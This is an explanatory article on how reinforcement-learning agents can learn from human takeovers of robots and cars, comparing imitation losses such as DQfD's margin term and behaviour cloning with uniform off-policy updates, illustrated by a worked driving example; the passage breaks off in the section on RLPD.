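# Human takeovers in reinforcement learning: demonstrations to imitate or ordinary off-policy experience

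## How human takeovers enter an agent's training data

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Errors by a real robot or car can cause damage, so engineers often have a human supervisor who can take control for part of an attempt and then hand it back. This period of human control is called a takeover, an "intervention" or a "correction".

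There are two main ways to train an agent on the data from human takeovers. One treats the human's actions as demonstrations for the agent to copy. The other treats them as ordinary experience, a record of what action was taken in a situation and what happened next. Which works better depends a good deal on how well the human acts, and the two approaches make different assumptions about that.

### States, actions and values

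At each step of a task, the agent is in a state s (for a robot arm, camera images plus readings of the arm's own position), takes an action a (such as a small movement of the gripper), receives a reward r and moves to the next state s′. Together, (s, a, r, s′) form one transition, and an episode is a run of transitions from start to finish. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of choosing a in s.

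Rewards in robot training are usually sparse. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave their robots a reward of 10 for completing a task and −0.05 for every other step. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting mildly favours quicker routes. In an example from the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

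The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the agent had the right values for the best policy, it could simply pick the action with the highest value in each state. In practice it has to estimate them from transitions, and the usual method goes one step at a time:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a target, which is the reward just observed, r, plus the discounted value of what comes next. That value is itself an estimate, and updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. If the episode ends with this step, the target is r alone.

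On-policy and off-policy methods differ in their choice of a′. Sarsa, an on-policy method, uses the next action chosen by the acting policy, so it learns the value of that policy. Q-learning uses whichever action has the highest estimated value in s′. It is off-policy because it learns about the best policy from data that another policy produced. Training on takeovers calls for off-policy learning, since the human's actions do not come from the agent's policy. However, combining off-policy data with bootstrapping and a neural network can make value estimates grow without bound, which is why specialists call the combination the "deadly triad".

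A robot arm has a continuous range of movements, so it is awkward to search for the best one at each update. Most of the systems discussed here therefore train two networks. The critic estimates action values with an update like the one above, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. In the critic's target, only a′ has to come from the current actor, while s, a, r and s′ can come from anyone. Both networks train on batches of past transitions stored in a replay buffer. This lets the system use each transition many times and mixes steps from different moments, so that batches aren't made up of nearly identical consecutive steps.

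### What the system records at a takeover

During training the actor proposes an action at every step. The robot executes it unless a human has taken over, in which case it executes the human's action. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that several later projects build on. Its operator can take control of a robot arm with a 3D mouse at any step, for up to a fixed number of steps, and can do so several times in one episode if necessary. In an earlier driving experiment in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the driver took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button.

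Every action is followed by a reward and a next state, whether the human or the agent chose it. A human transition (one whose action the human chose) therefore has the same form as an agent transition, and the system needs only one more item to tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues store (s, a, I, r, d, s′), where s is the state, a is always the executed action, I is 1 if the human chose that action and 0 if the agent did, r is the reward, d marks whether the task succeeded, and s′ is the next state.

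The robot never carries out the proposed action that the human overrode, so nobody observes its reward or the state it would have led to. Some systems still store the proposal. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the human's action as preferred and the agent's proposal as rejected, and later uses the pair as a comparison. Its ordinary reinforcement-learning update still leaves out the rejected action because there is no outcome to learn from. A critic can estimate a value for that action, but only by extrapolating from other transitions.

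In this format, the pre-takeover step, which is the agent's last transition before the human takes control, is recorded like any other agent transition, with a flag of 0 and the agent's own action. Only its next state is unusual, because the human takes over there.

Many systems also separate transitions by source when storing them. HIL-SERL has one buffer for human demonstrations, usually 20 to 30, and another for experience from the training run. Takeover steps go into both buffers, while agent steps go only into the second. *BEE* (2026) and *Res-HIL* (2026) describe the same arrangement. *Res-HIL* draws half of each training batch from each buffer so that rare corrections continue to influence training.

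Half of each batch is reserved for human transitions, from both demonstrations and takeovers. If the human controls 10% of the steps in a training run, about a tenth of the other half is human too, which brings the total to about 55%. A system can therefore apply the same loss to every transition and still train mostly on what the human did.

*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) points out that the buffer contains both transitions close to what the current policy would do and corrective actions that may be far from it.

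### How a takeover differs from a full demonstration

In a full demonstration, the human performs the whole task. The simplest way to learn from it is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. Training minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. This loss falls as the policy gives more probability to the human's actions, and it does not depend on rewards.

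The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how small errors in behaviour cloning accumulate and lead the robot into states where it has no example to follow. In the worst case, the error grows with the square of the episode's length, according to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026). DAgger, a method from 2011, reduces this growth to linear by letting the learner act, asking an expert for the right action in the states the learner reaches, and training on the answers.

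Takeovers grew out of a practical difficulty with that procedure. A person who steers a car that does not respond, or responds only at random moments, gets poor feedback and may start to steer differently. Kelly and colleagues therefore gave the expert uninterrupted control. The expert watches, takes over when the car enters a region that he or she judges unsafe, brings it back, and lets go. In symbols, with g(x) = 1 if the state x lies outside the set the expert considers safe and g(x) = 0 otherwise:

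executed action = g(x) · (human's action) + (1 − g(x)) · (agent's action)

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, call corrections of this kind "short demonstrations". The term describes the format fairly, but the shortness changes what a reward means. A demonstration runs to the end of the task, so its final reward results from the human's actions alone. After a takeover, the agent often has to finish the task itself, so its later actions help determine whether any reward arrives. The length of a takeover depends on the stage of training. The HIL-SERL operators began with long, sparse takeovers while the policy was immature, and shorter ones sufficed as it improved.

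A takeover also begins in a state that the agent's own errors produced. A skilled person who demonstrates inserting a memory card will seldom leave it tilted against the edge of the slot, but a half-trained robot may do so often. Takeovers therefore contain recoveries that full demonstrations mostly lack. Once the agent has stopped making a certain mistake, though, the old corrections of that mistake concern states it rarely visits.

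People take over when they judge that the agent is failing. The operator in *Res-HIL* steps in when the current motion looks likely to cause failure, damage or an irreversible departure from the task, and returns control once the robot is back in a recoverable state. To see what people do when left to their own judgement, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for a total of about 200,000 transitions. They treat the human as a rule for when to intervene and a separate policy for how to act.

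The quality of the agent's latest action did little to predict when people took over, since it was nearly the same in states with and without a takeover. Takeovers tended to follow stretches in which the estimated value of the state had levelled off or dropped. A prediction rule based on this stalled progress caught 61% of held-out interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on the latest action. Both rules raised many false alarms, since only 17.5% of the interventions predicted by the first rule occurred, and 11% of those predicted by the second. The timing of a takeover therefore reflects the agent's recent progress, but it does not reliably identify a single bad action just before it.

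A human who decides to step in may not then act well. Noticing that a robot is stuck is easier than freeing it, and Teegavarapu and colleagues scored takeover actions as further from optimal than full demonstrations. The human may also rely on things the agent cannot detect. In Kelly and colleagues' notation, the expert responds to the full state and the agent only to an observation of it. If two situations look identical to the agent but different to the human, the human may act differently in each, which gives the agent contradictory examples to copy.

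### Two losses for the same record

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Write RL(s, a, r, s′) for the reinforcement-learning loss on one transition, which includes the squared gap between Q(s,a) and its bootstrapped target and, where there is an actor, the actor's part as well. The uniform update uses this loss for everything:

L = average over all transitions of RL(s, a, r, s′)

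The flag I does not appear in it. The hybrid loss brings the flag in and adds an imitation term:

L = average over all transitions of [ RL(s, a, r, s′) + λ · I · Im(s, a) ]

Im(s, a) is a penalty for departing from the recorded action, for instance the −log π(a|s) of behaviour cloning. Since I is 0 on agent transitions, the penalty applies only to the human's steps. The weight λ sets the penalty's strength. At λ = 0 the hybrid loss reduces to the uniform update, and when λ is very large the imitation term far outweighs the rewards.

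The imitation term can take several forms. Teegavarapu and colleagues use −log π(a|s) on takeover steps, with λ fixed at about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues penalise the distance between the actor's action and a model of the human's, with a λ that varies from state to state. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations, an older method for agents with a limited set of actions, uses a margin term that pushes the value of the human's action above that of every other action by a fixed amount. HIL-SERL has no imitation term.

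The hybrid loss makes an action more likely simply because the human chose it, whereas the uniform update can do so only through the rewards that followed. The hybrid loss thus assumes that the human's action is worth copying in the state where it occurred, and λ sets the strength of that assumption. The uniform update assumes less about the human but relies more on the critic, which needs data on enough outcomes to tell good actions from bad ones. Early in training the critic often lacks that data, and Zhao and colleagues warn that following its estimates is unreliable at that stage because they are still inaccurate.

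### A driving example

In *RLIF*, Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard right before a collision. Braking is better than crashing, but a car that learned only to brake at the last moment would not have learned to drive in a way that avoids the emergency. A two-state problem shows this with numbers. In state A, there is an obstacle ahead and every action ends the episode. State P comes earlier, when the car can still choose its speed. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

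| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | fast | 0 | state A |
| P | slow | 0.3 | episode ends |
| A | brake | 0.5 | episode ends |
| A | steer | 0.8 | episode ends |
| A | continue | 0 | episode ends |

The human always takes over at A and brakes. Braking is better than driving on and worse than steering round the obstacle, so this supervisor is helpful but not optimal.

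An episode in which the agent picks "fast" leaves two transitions in the replay buffer. One is the pre-takeover step (P, fast, 0, A) with I = 0, and the other is the human transition (A, brake, 0.5, end) with I = 1. The car does not carry out the agent's proposed action at A, so every record from that state has "brake" as its action, and the 0.8 for steering never appears in the data.

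## Adding an imitation term to the human's actions

In the driving example, the car only ever brakes at A, but the critic's network outputs a value for every action, including steering and driving on. No observed outcome has shaped the values for those two actions. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) added the margin term to address this problem when learning from recordings of a person playing Atari video games. They designed their method, DQfD, for full demonstrations recorded before training, and later researchers applied the same loss to takeovers.

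### Values for actions that nobody tried

Suppose the critic is a newly initialized network that gives "continue" at A a value of 2. The Q-learning target for "fast" at P then becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, although no reward in the problem exceeds 0.8. If other states lead to P, their targets rise as well. The update always takes the maximum, so it selects whichever untried action has the highest value by chance.

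An agent that acts for itself eventually corrects such an error, because it drives on, crashes, receives 0 and lowers the estimate. An agent still training on recordings can't do this, and neither can a car whose supervisor always takes over at A.

Hester and colleagues therefore added a loss that compares the human's action a_H with all the others:

J_E = max over a of [ Q(s,a) + l(a_H, a) ] − Q(s,a_H)

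Here l is 0 for the human's own action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is zero when the value of the human's action exceeds every other action's value by at least 0.8. With braking at 0.5 and "continue" at 2, the loss is 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3. There are no outcome data to keep the value of "continue" at 2, so training can lower it, along with the value of steering, to −0.3 or below. The highest value at A is then 0.5, and the target for "fast" settles at 0.45, which is what a car that brakes at A actually obtains.

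Hester and colleagues call this grounding the unseen actions in reasonable values. The values are reasonable in that they are no longer the maximum, but they aren't estimates of anything. Steering's true value is 0.8, and its new value of −0.3 is just the value of braking minus the margin.

### DQfD's losses and its store of demonstrations

The full DQfD loss has four parts:

J = J_1 + λ₁ J_10 + λ₂ J_E + λ₃ J_L2

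J_1 is the one-step Q-learning loss. It uses two copies of the network. The current one selects the best next action, and an older one, refreshed every 10,000 steps, is used to estimate that action's value. This reduces the upward bias from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. J_10 adds up ten observed rewards before bootstrapping, so a reward late in a demonstration reaches earlier states sooner. Around a takeover, those ten steps can mix the agent's actions with the human's. J_L2 penalises large network weights to limit overfitting on a small set of demonstrations. Hester and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 and λ₃ to 0.00001.

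Only the margin term treats human and agent transitions differently. The two Q-learning losses apply to every transition, while the margin term's weight, λ₂, is 0 on the agent's own transitions. The margin term would not be enough by itself, because it compares actions within one state and does not make the values of consecutive states consistent. Without that consistency, Q-learning would have no sound starting point once the agent began to act.

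The agent trains on 750,000 batches of demonstrations before it starts to play. Its own transitions then join the demonstrations in the buffer. When the buffer is full, new agent transitions replace the oldest ones, but the demonstrations stay permanently. Demonstrations also get a sampling bonus. The chance of drawing a transition is proportional to (|δ| + ε)^0.4, where δ is the latest gap between its value and its target, and ε is 1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for agent transitions. When both have a gap of 1, a demonstration is about 1.3 times as likely to be drawn as an agent transition, but at a gap of 0 it is about 16 times as likely, so the bonus matters most once the values have settled.

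### What the margin term achieved on Atari

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 games, in which the agent sees the screen and chooses among 18 actions. A person had played each game three to twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. They compared DQfD with a strong Q-learning agent trained without demonstrations and a network trained only to predict the person's actions.

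Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the Q-learning agent on 41 of the 42 games, and the Q-learning agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat pure imitation on 39 games. Pure imitation stayed below the demonstrator's level in every game, while DQfD beat the person's best episode in 14. In two of those 14, Breakout and Pong, the person played much worse than the Q-learning agent, so a weak demonstrator did not hold DQfD back permanently in those games. On 13 games, DQfD failed to beat even the person's worst episode.

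DQfD also had extra data and long pre-training, so its early lead alone doesn't show that the margin term helps. Hester and colleagues tested removing individual losses on two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin term, the agent's scores started much lower and improved more slowly, although it still had the demonstrations and the pre-training. Removing the 10-step loss hurt the initial scores nearly as much.

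Hester and colleagues compared DQfD on the same two games with methods that only replay the human's data. Replay Buffer Spiking fills the buffer with demonstrations before training as usual. Human Experience Replay keeps the demonstrations and mixes them into every batch. Both use uniform updates, and both did much worse than DQfD, even with the same prioritised sampling and 10-step returns.

This is direct evidence for an imitation term, but it comes from two games on which DQfD had set records, and one of them, Montezuma's Revenge, is known for its sparse rewards. The person also played alone and never took over in a situation the agent had created. Takeover data differ in the states they cover and the agent experience around them, so the result only partly applies to takeovers.

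Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories (ADET), which replaces the margin with a cross-entropy loss, came out behind DQfD but well ahead of the two replay-only methods. Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive action supervision in reinforcement learning from real-world multi-agent demonstrations*, use a loss of this kind to learn from the movements of professional footballers:

−log [ exp Q(s,a_H) / sum over a of exp Q(s,a) ]

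The fraction turns the action values into probabilities, and the loss falls as the human's action becomes more probable. Unlike the margin loss, it never reaches zero, so it keeps widening the gap between the value of the human's action and the values of the others, though more and more weakly. Fujii and colleagues chose this loss because, with limited data, they trusted the recorded actions more than the approximate values.

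### What the margin does to correct values

The margin loss is zero only if, in every flagged state, the human's action is worth at least 0.8 more than each alternative. This is a much stronger condition than the human's action being the best one. At the true values for A, steering plus the margin comes to 1.6 and braking is worth 0.5, so the loss is 1.1. A critic that already had the true values would have to move away from them to reduce the loss.

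To see how far the values move, give the critic better data than the supervised drives provide: one transition each for braking, steering and continuing at A, perhaps because the car also made some trips alone. Only braking carries the flag. Write b, s and c for the three values. Training then minimises

(b − 0.5)² + (s − 0.8)² + c² + λ [ max(b, s + 0.8, c + 0.8) − b ]

As long as steering is the closest rival to braking, the squared errors and the margin term balance at b = 0.5 + λ/2 and s = 0.8 − λ/2. With λ = 1, as in DQfD, braking is valued at 1.0 and steering at 0.3, so braking now ranks above steering even though the data include the outcome of steering. This reversal happens whenever λ exceeds 0.3, the true gap between the two actions' values. At λ = 1.1, braking exceeds steering by the full margin of 0.8, and a larger λ has no further effect.

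The error then propagates back to P. The correct target for "fast" at P is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but valuing braking at 1.0 raises it to 0.9. A car that has learned these values will brake at A and collect 0.5, so "fast" actually yields 0.45, half of what the critic predicts. In the original example, this doesn't change the car's choice at P, because driving slowly is worth only 0.3. If driving slowly were worth 0.6, the car would wrongly choose to drive fast.

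The imitation term causes a similar distortion when the human always picks the best action. Suppose the supervisor steers round the obstacle, and steering is really worth 0.3 more than braking, which is 0.5 short of the margin. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when steering is valued at 1.05 and braking at 0.25. The car now chooses correctly at A, but the target for "fast" is 0.945, further from the true value than when the human braked. The values stay accurate only if the true gap between steering and braking is at least 0.8.

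Gaps that large are unusual for a single step. In the earlier discounting example, a two-step delay reduced the return by only 0.02, and the margin is forty times as large. The right margin also depends on the scale of the rewards. Hester and colleagues compressed game scores using sign(r) · log(1 + |r|). If the logarithm is natural, a single point becomes about 0.7, so their margin is equivalent to slightly more than one point on the screen.

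The method can work even if the human is imperfect. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) applied the margin loss to expert actions that an agent requested during training, in states where its value estimates were unusually uncertain. It required an expert who performed well but not optimally, and the agents went on to outperform the expert on four tasks. To do so, their own experience had to outweigh the margin term wherever that term favoured a worse action.

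### When more agent data corrects the bias

In the driving example, the balance depends on how many transitions of each kind come from A. The table shows where the minimum lies for each human braking step, with λ = 1. The braking count includes the human's step and the agent's own braking steps.

| Braking steps | Steering steps | Value of braking (true 0.5) | Value of steering (true 0.8) | Action chosen |
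|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | brake |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.75 | brake |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | brake |
| 10 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.75 | steer |

Ten times as much steering data corrects the value of steering but leaves the value of braking too high, because the margin term still applies to every recorded braking step. To correct both values, the agent has to try both actions repeatedly in that state, but an agent that already prefers braking will seldom steer. DQfD's agent takes a random action 1% of the time, so with three actions to choose from, it would steer by chance about once in 300 visits.

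If the supervisor always takes over at A, the agent never acts there, and more driving elsewhere adds no outcomes from A. Sampling rules can also preserve the bias. When human transitions fill a fixed half of each batch, their share of training stays the same however much experience the agent collects, and DQfD's priority bonus has a similar effect. The Atari agents were better placed to correct the bias because they played for up to 200 million steps, and nobody stopped them from reaching the demonstrator's states and trying other actions there.

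Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, tested whether demonstrations should stay in the training batches permanently. Their method, ForgER, starts with batches containing only demonstrations and gradually reduces their share to zero. In a simulated lunar lander, with good demonstrations from a trained agent, performance improved greatly only after the demonstrations were gone. It dipped briefly as they were phased out, then rose well above the demonstrator's level. Removing them immediately after pre-training was too early, because the agent still needed them. On a wood-chopping task in the game Minecraft, ForgER scored 62 and DQfD scored 49.

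Standard DQfD did better with demonstrations of mediocre landings than with good ones. Skrynnik and colleagues suggest that the mediocre landings covered more varied states and actions, which the margin loss could not fit as closely. When the demonstrations were crash landings, the agent did better the sooner they were removed. These results support the view that the margin term helps most early in training and hinders the agent later, although the best time to drop it varied by task.

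*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) applied DQfD's loss to actual takeovers, again with a margin of 0.8. Five simulated drones defended an airport against an intruder, and each could turn one way or the other at every step. People either controlled the drones from the start or corrected drones that had already been trained. The researchers collected 500 demonstrations of each kind and drew 30% of each batch from them. A new agent that learned from the corrections won more than 80% of its trials within 1,000 episodes, while one without demonstrations needed several thousand. Agents also learned significantly faster from corrections than from full human demonstrations.

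The advantage may come partly from the trained drones that people were correcting, and partly from keeping only episodes that ended in a win. The researchers didn't train on the same corrections without the margin term, so the experiment shows that takeovers can be a good source of data for DQfD, but not how much that term contributed.

### Imitation in the actor instead of the critic

With a robot arm's continuous movements, it makes little sense to demand that one of them beat all its neighbours by 0.8. Systems with a separate actor usually add behaviour cloning to the actor's loss instead:

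actor loss = average of [ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ · I · distance(π(s), a_H) ]

critic loss = average of [ Q(s,a) − (r + γ Q(s′,a′)) ]², with a′ chosen by the actor

The first part of the actor loss favours actions that the critic rates highly, and the second pulls the actor towards what the human did. If these actions differ, the actor ends up somewhere in between. Suppose the critic's value peaks at a steering angle of 10 degrees and the human steered by 4. If each part of the loss grows with the square of the distance from its respective angle, at the same rate, the actor will steer by 7 degrees.

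The flag I does not appear in the critic's loss, so the imitation term never raises the recorded value of the human's action. It affects the critic only through a′, the action the actor would take next. If cloning makes the car brake at A, the critic can still learn that braking is worth 0.5, and the target for "fast" becomes 0.45. The target would be 0.72 if the car steered, but 0.45 is correct for a car that brakes. In the variant where driving slowly is worth 0.6, this car slows down at P, whereas the margin term would have sent it into A at full speed. Imitating a poor human still keeps the agent from taking the better action at A, but it doesn't inflate the critic's predictions.

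Cloning also helps with untried actions, whose values the critic may estimate badly. An actor that stays near the recorded actions picks an a′ for which the critic has some data, so wild estimates are less likely to enter the targets. This matters most when there is little data.

*ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, a large pre-trained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a loss of the form β × cloning + η × (−Q). Once the robot starts to act, a human can take over, and the corrections join the demonstrations in a buffer that supplies half of each batch. *ConRFT* lowers β and raises η for this stage, but neither weight depends on the state or on how well the human acted.

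They keep some cloning in the loss to prevent sudden policy changes and make exploration safer. As they write the loss, however, cloning covers both buffers during this stage, so the actor also imitates the agent's own past actions. The human's extra influence comes from the reserved half of the batch, not from a flag that switches the term on. The term therefore partly limits rapid policy change and only partly favors the human's actions.

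On eight tasks with a real robot arm, ConRFT raised the average success rate from 39.4% before the robot began to practise to 96.3%. HG-DAgger, which fine-tunes the same model by copying the human's corrections, reached 65% from the same starting average. On the task of hanging a decorative knot, HG-DAgger's success rate fell from 55% to 50%. Chen and colleagues blame inconsistent corrections, such as different insertion angles on different attempts. ConRFT reached 100% on that task, so learning from rewards can apparently overcome a good deal of inconsistency even when the loss still includes an imitation term.

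HIL-SERL, the system without an imitation term, averaged only 31.9% in the same training time. This is weak evidence about cloning, because HIL-SERL began with an untrained policy and ConRFT with a pre-trained model. Chen and colleagues got clearer evidence from the training stage before the robot acts. Training on the demonstrations with a cautious form of Q-learning and no cloning gave 0% success on every task, while adding cloning gave the 39.4%. As in DQfD's pre-training, values learned from a few demonstrations were a poor guide without an imitation term.

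### Marking corrections as good in advance

A system can also favour the human without an extra term in the loss. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Their training method, RECAP, first fits a value function that predicts how many steps remain until success. It then computes each action's advantage, which is how much better things went over the next few steps than the value function had predicted:

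A = rewards over the next N steps + V(state after N steps) − V(current state)

An action gets the label "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns by supervised training to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. At deployment, the policy receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

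The agent's own actions get the positive label or not depending on their estimated advantage, but human corrections always get it. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable, assuming that human experts "always provide good corrective actions". Later in the paper, they write that even expert operators can't guarantee corrections of consistent quality, that stepping in is disruptive, and that corrections won't improve finer points such as speed. They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone.

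In the driving example, suppose half the transitions from A are human braking and half are the agent steering. The value of A is then their average, 0.65, which gives braking an advantage of −0.15 and steering one of +0.15. With a threshold of 0, only steering would be labelled positive on advantage alone, but RECAP would label both as positive, and the car would learn to brake about as often as it steers. RECAP's assumption is milder than DQfD's, since the human's action only has to be good enough to copy, not better than the alternatives. The value function also does not use the label, so labelling a poor correction as positive does not raise the predicted value of the state.

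RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from the whole method. Corrections were not always necessary, since two rounds of T-shirt folding practice without them raised successful folds per hour by 50%. In the conference version of *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report that training only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts, gave worse results on laundry. They compare the fixed label to DAgger's treatment of the expert, and note that the learned advantages could supply the label instead and that their labelling scheme may not be optimal.

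Other projects have made the same choice. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a humanoid shop robot and gives corrections a positive signal regardless of their estimated advantage. *Training in Deployment* (2026) uses no learned values and bases its training signal on who produced each action.

The fixed label is harder to justify when people find the robot difficult to control. *ROVE* (2026) studies a humanoid with dexterous hands, whose operators often hesitate or pull a hand back just after taking over. It compares two ways of labelling the later part of each takeover, once the operator has adjusted. A version of RECAP labelled all of it positive, while the paper's own method used estimated advantages, as for any other data. The paper's method had the higher average success rate over two tasks, but it also trained its critic differently, so the labels may explain only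 part of the difference. Imitating the human's actions without a critic left the robot worse at both tasks than it was before the corrections.

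## Giving every transition the same update

Each method in the previous section favours the human's action before its outcome is known. With a uniform update, the car learns the value of the human's action from its outcome, as it would for any other action. Braking at A counts as something the car once did in that state for a reward of 0.5, and the car will prefer it only if it estimates that its other options are worse.

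### Why the critic need not know who acted

In the one-step target, only a′ has to come from the agent's current policy. The reward and the next state come from the car and the road, which respond to hard braking the same way whether the human or the agent brakes. The target also doesn't use the probability that the human would choose the action, so the same formula works for actions from a skilled driver, a poor driver or a random-number generator. DQfD's ten-step returns lack this property because they include rewards from later actions that the agent might not have taken.

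In the driving example, the human transition moves the value of braking to 0.5 and then has no further effect. If the buffer also holds a record of steering, the value of steering moves to 0.8 and the car steers. The number of records of each action doesn't change this. With ten braking steps and one steering step, training minimises 10(b − 0.5)² + (s − 0.8)², where b and s are the values of braking and steering, and the minimum is still at b = 0.5 and s = 0.8. With the margin term, the same counts left braking with the higher value.

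There is an exception when the human can see something the agent can't, because the outcome of an action can then depend on who took it, even given what the agent observes. Suppose a safety driver steers left only after checking a mirror that the car's cameras don't cover. Every record of steering left ends well because the driver chose safe moments. The critic receives only the camera images, so it learns a high value for steering left in general, and the car may later steer into traffic.

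### Conditions for learning the right values

When a program stores a separate value for every state-action pair, Q-learning converges to the values of the best policy if it keeps updating every pair, the observed rewards are the right ones, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace (its sum grows without limit while the sum of its squares stays finite). These conditions don't require the human to act well, but they do require continued updates for every pair, including those with actions that a supervisor is there to prevent.

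A robot that works from camera images can't try every action in every state. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee with a weaker requirement. Its algorithm, Hy-Q, fits action values to a fixed set of prior data and the data that the current policy collects, using the same squared error for both. Hy-Q is guaranteed to eventually do about as well as any policy whose states and actions the prior data cover, even if those data mix good and bad behaviour.

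The proof splits the agent's shortfall into the amount by which the critic undervalues the good policy and the amount by which it overvalues the agent's own policy. The prior data keep the first amount small. The agent's own experience corrects the second, because an agent following a policy with inflated values goes to the states where the values are wrong and collects data there. Song and colleagues show with a three-state example why the prior data aren't enough. From the start, going left leads to a room where both actions earn 1. Going right leads to a room where one action earns 1 and the other nothing, and the prior data contain no visit to it. The two directions look equally good, so the agent may go right and then pick the wrong action. One such visit gives it the data to correct the mistake.

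The amount of data needed grows with the square of a coefficient that measures how badly the prior data cover the good policy. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that if the prior data cover no near-optimal policy, Hy-Q's guarantee can be much worse than that of an agent with no prior data. Hy-Q's proof also needs assumptions about the structure of the task and which value functions the critic can represent, and these are hard to check for a neural network. It also assumes that the agent carries out its own choices during practice, so a supervisor who overrides some of them removes some of the data that the second half of the argument depends on.

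Song and colleagues tested how much bad data Hy-Q tolerates on Montezuma's Revenge. They took 100,000 transitions from a trained agent that scored about 6,400 and made two further versions in which random play replaced 20% or 50% of the transitions. DQfD did well on the pure data, worse with 20% random play, and failed with 50%. Hy-Q succeeded on all three. The earlier DQfD experiments had found the opposite on this game: uniform updates did far worse than the margin term. Those experiments used fewer demonstrations, which came from a person, so the two results are compatible, but they suggest that a uniform update needs more prior data to start learning.

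### When outcomes are a better guide than imitation

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two ways of learning from a fixed dataset, without further practice. They describe the quality of the data by a number C*. It is the largest ratio between the best policy's share of visits to a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. If the data come from the best policy, C* is 1. Let |S| be the number of states, N the number of transitions and H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of the task, with a return of at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfalls are at most

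cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

reinforcement learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

More data shrinks every term except the first one for cloning. With γ = 0.9, H is 10, and a C* of only 1.02 leaves a possible shortfall of about 0.1 however much data there is. This disadvantage of imitating an imperfect human grows with the length of the task. If the human is perfect, C* is 1 and the first term disappears. Kumar and colleagues prove that no method using only the fixed data can then improve on cloning in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

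Even with nearly perfect data, reinforcement learning can outperform cloning if only a few states require a precise action. For example, a gripper can approach an object along many paths but has to close on it correctly. Cloning trains the policy to reproduce the exact approach, while reinforcement learning can use rewards to learn that many approaches work.

In simulated grasping tasks, Kumar and colleagues trained cloning on expert data and reinforcement learning on the same amount of data from a noisy expert, including failed attempts. Cloning succeeded 15%, 17% and 33% of the time on the three tasks, and reinforcement learning succeeded 86%, 90% and 92% of the time. On human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand, both methods failed on one of four tasks. On the other three, reinforcement learning did worse than cloning before the researchers tuned it. After tuning, it did better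 on one, about the same on another and worse on the third.

Both the theory and these experiments use a cautious form of reinforcement learning that keeps value estimates low for actions the data don't support. A plain uniform update lacks this safeguard and relies on the agent's practice to reveal estimates that are too high.

### RLPD

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, asked whether an ordinary off-policy algorithm could use prior data without pre-training or an imitation term. Simply adding the data to a standard actor-critic algorithm gave comparatively poor results. Their method, RLPD, still applies the same loss to every transition but changes the training procedure.

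Half of each batch comes from the prior data and half from the agent's own experience. Performance was not very sensitive to the exact split, and half was the best compromise between speed and stability. Putting all the data into one buffer at the start worked less well when there was a lot of mediocre prior data, because the agent's new experience made up too little of each batch.

The second change limits the values of untried actions, the problem that led Hester and colleagues to the margin term. Ball and colleagues add layer normalization, which rescales the outputs of a layer so that their overall size stays bounded. The critic's final value is a weighted sum of these outputs:

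|Q(s,a)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ψ(s,a)‖ ≤ ‖w‖

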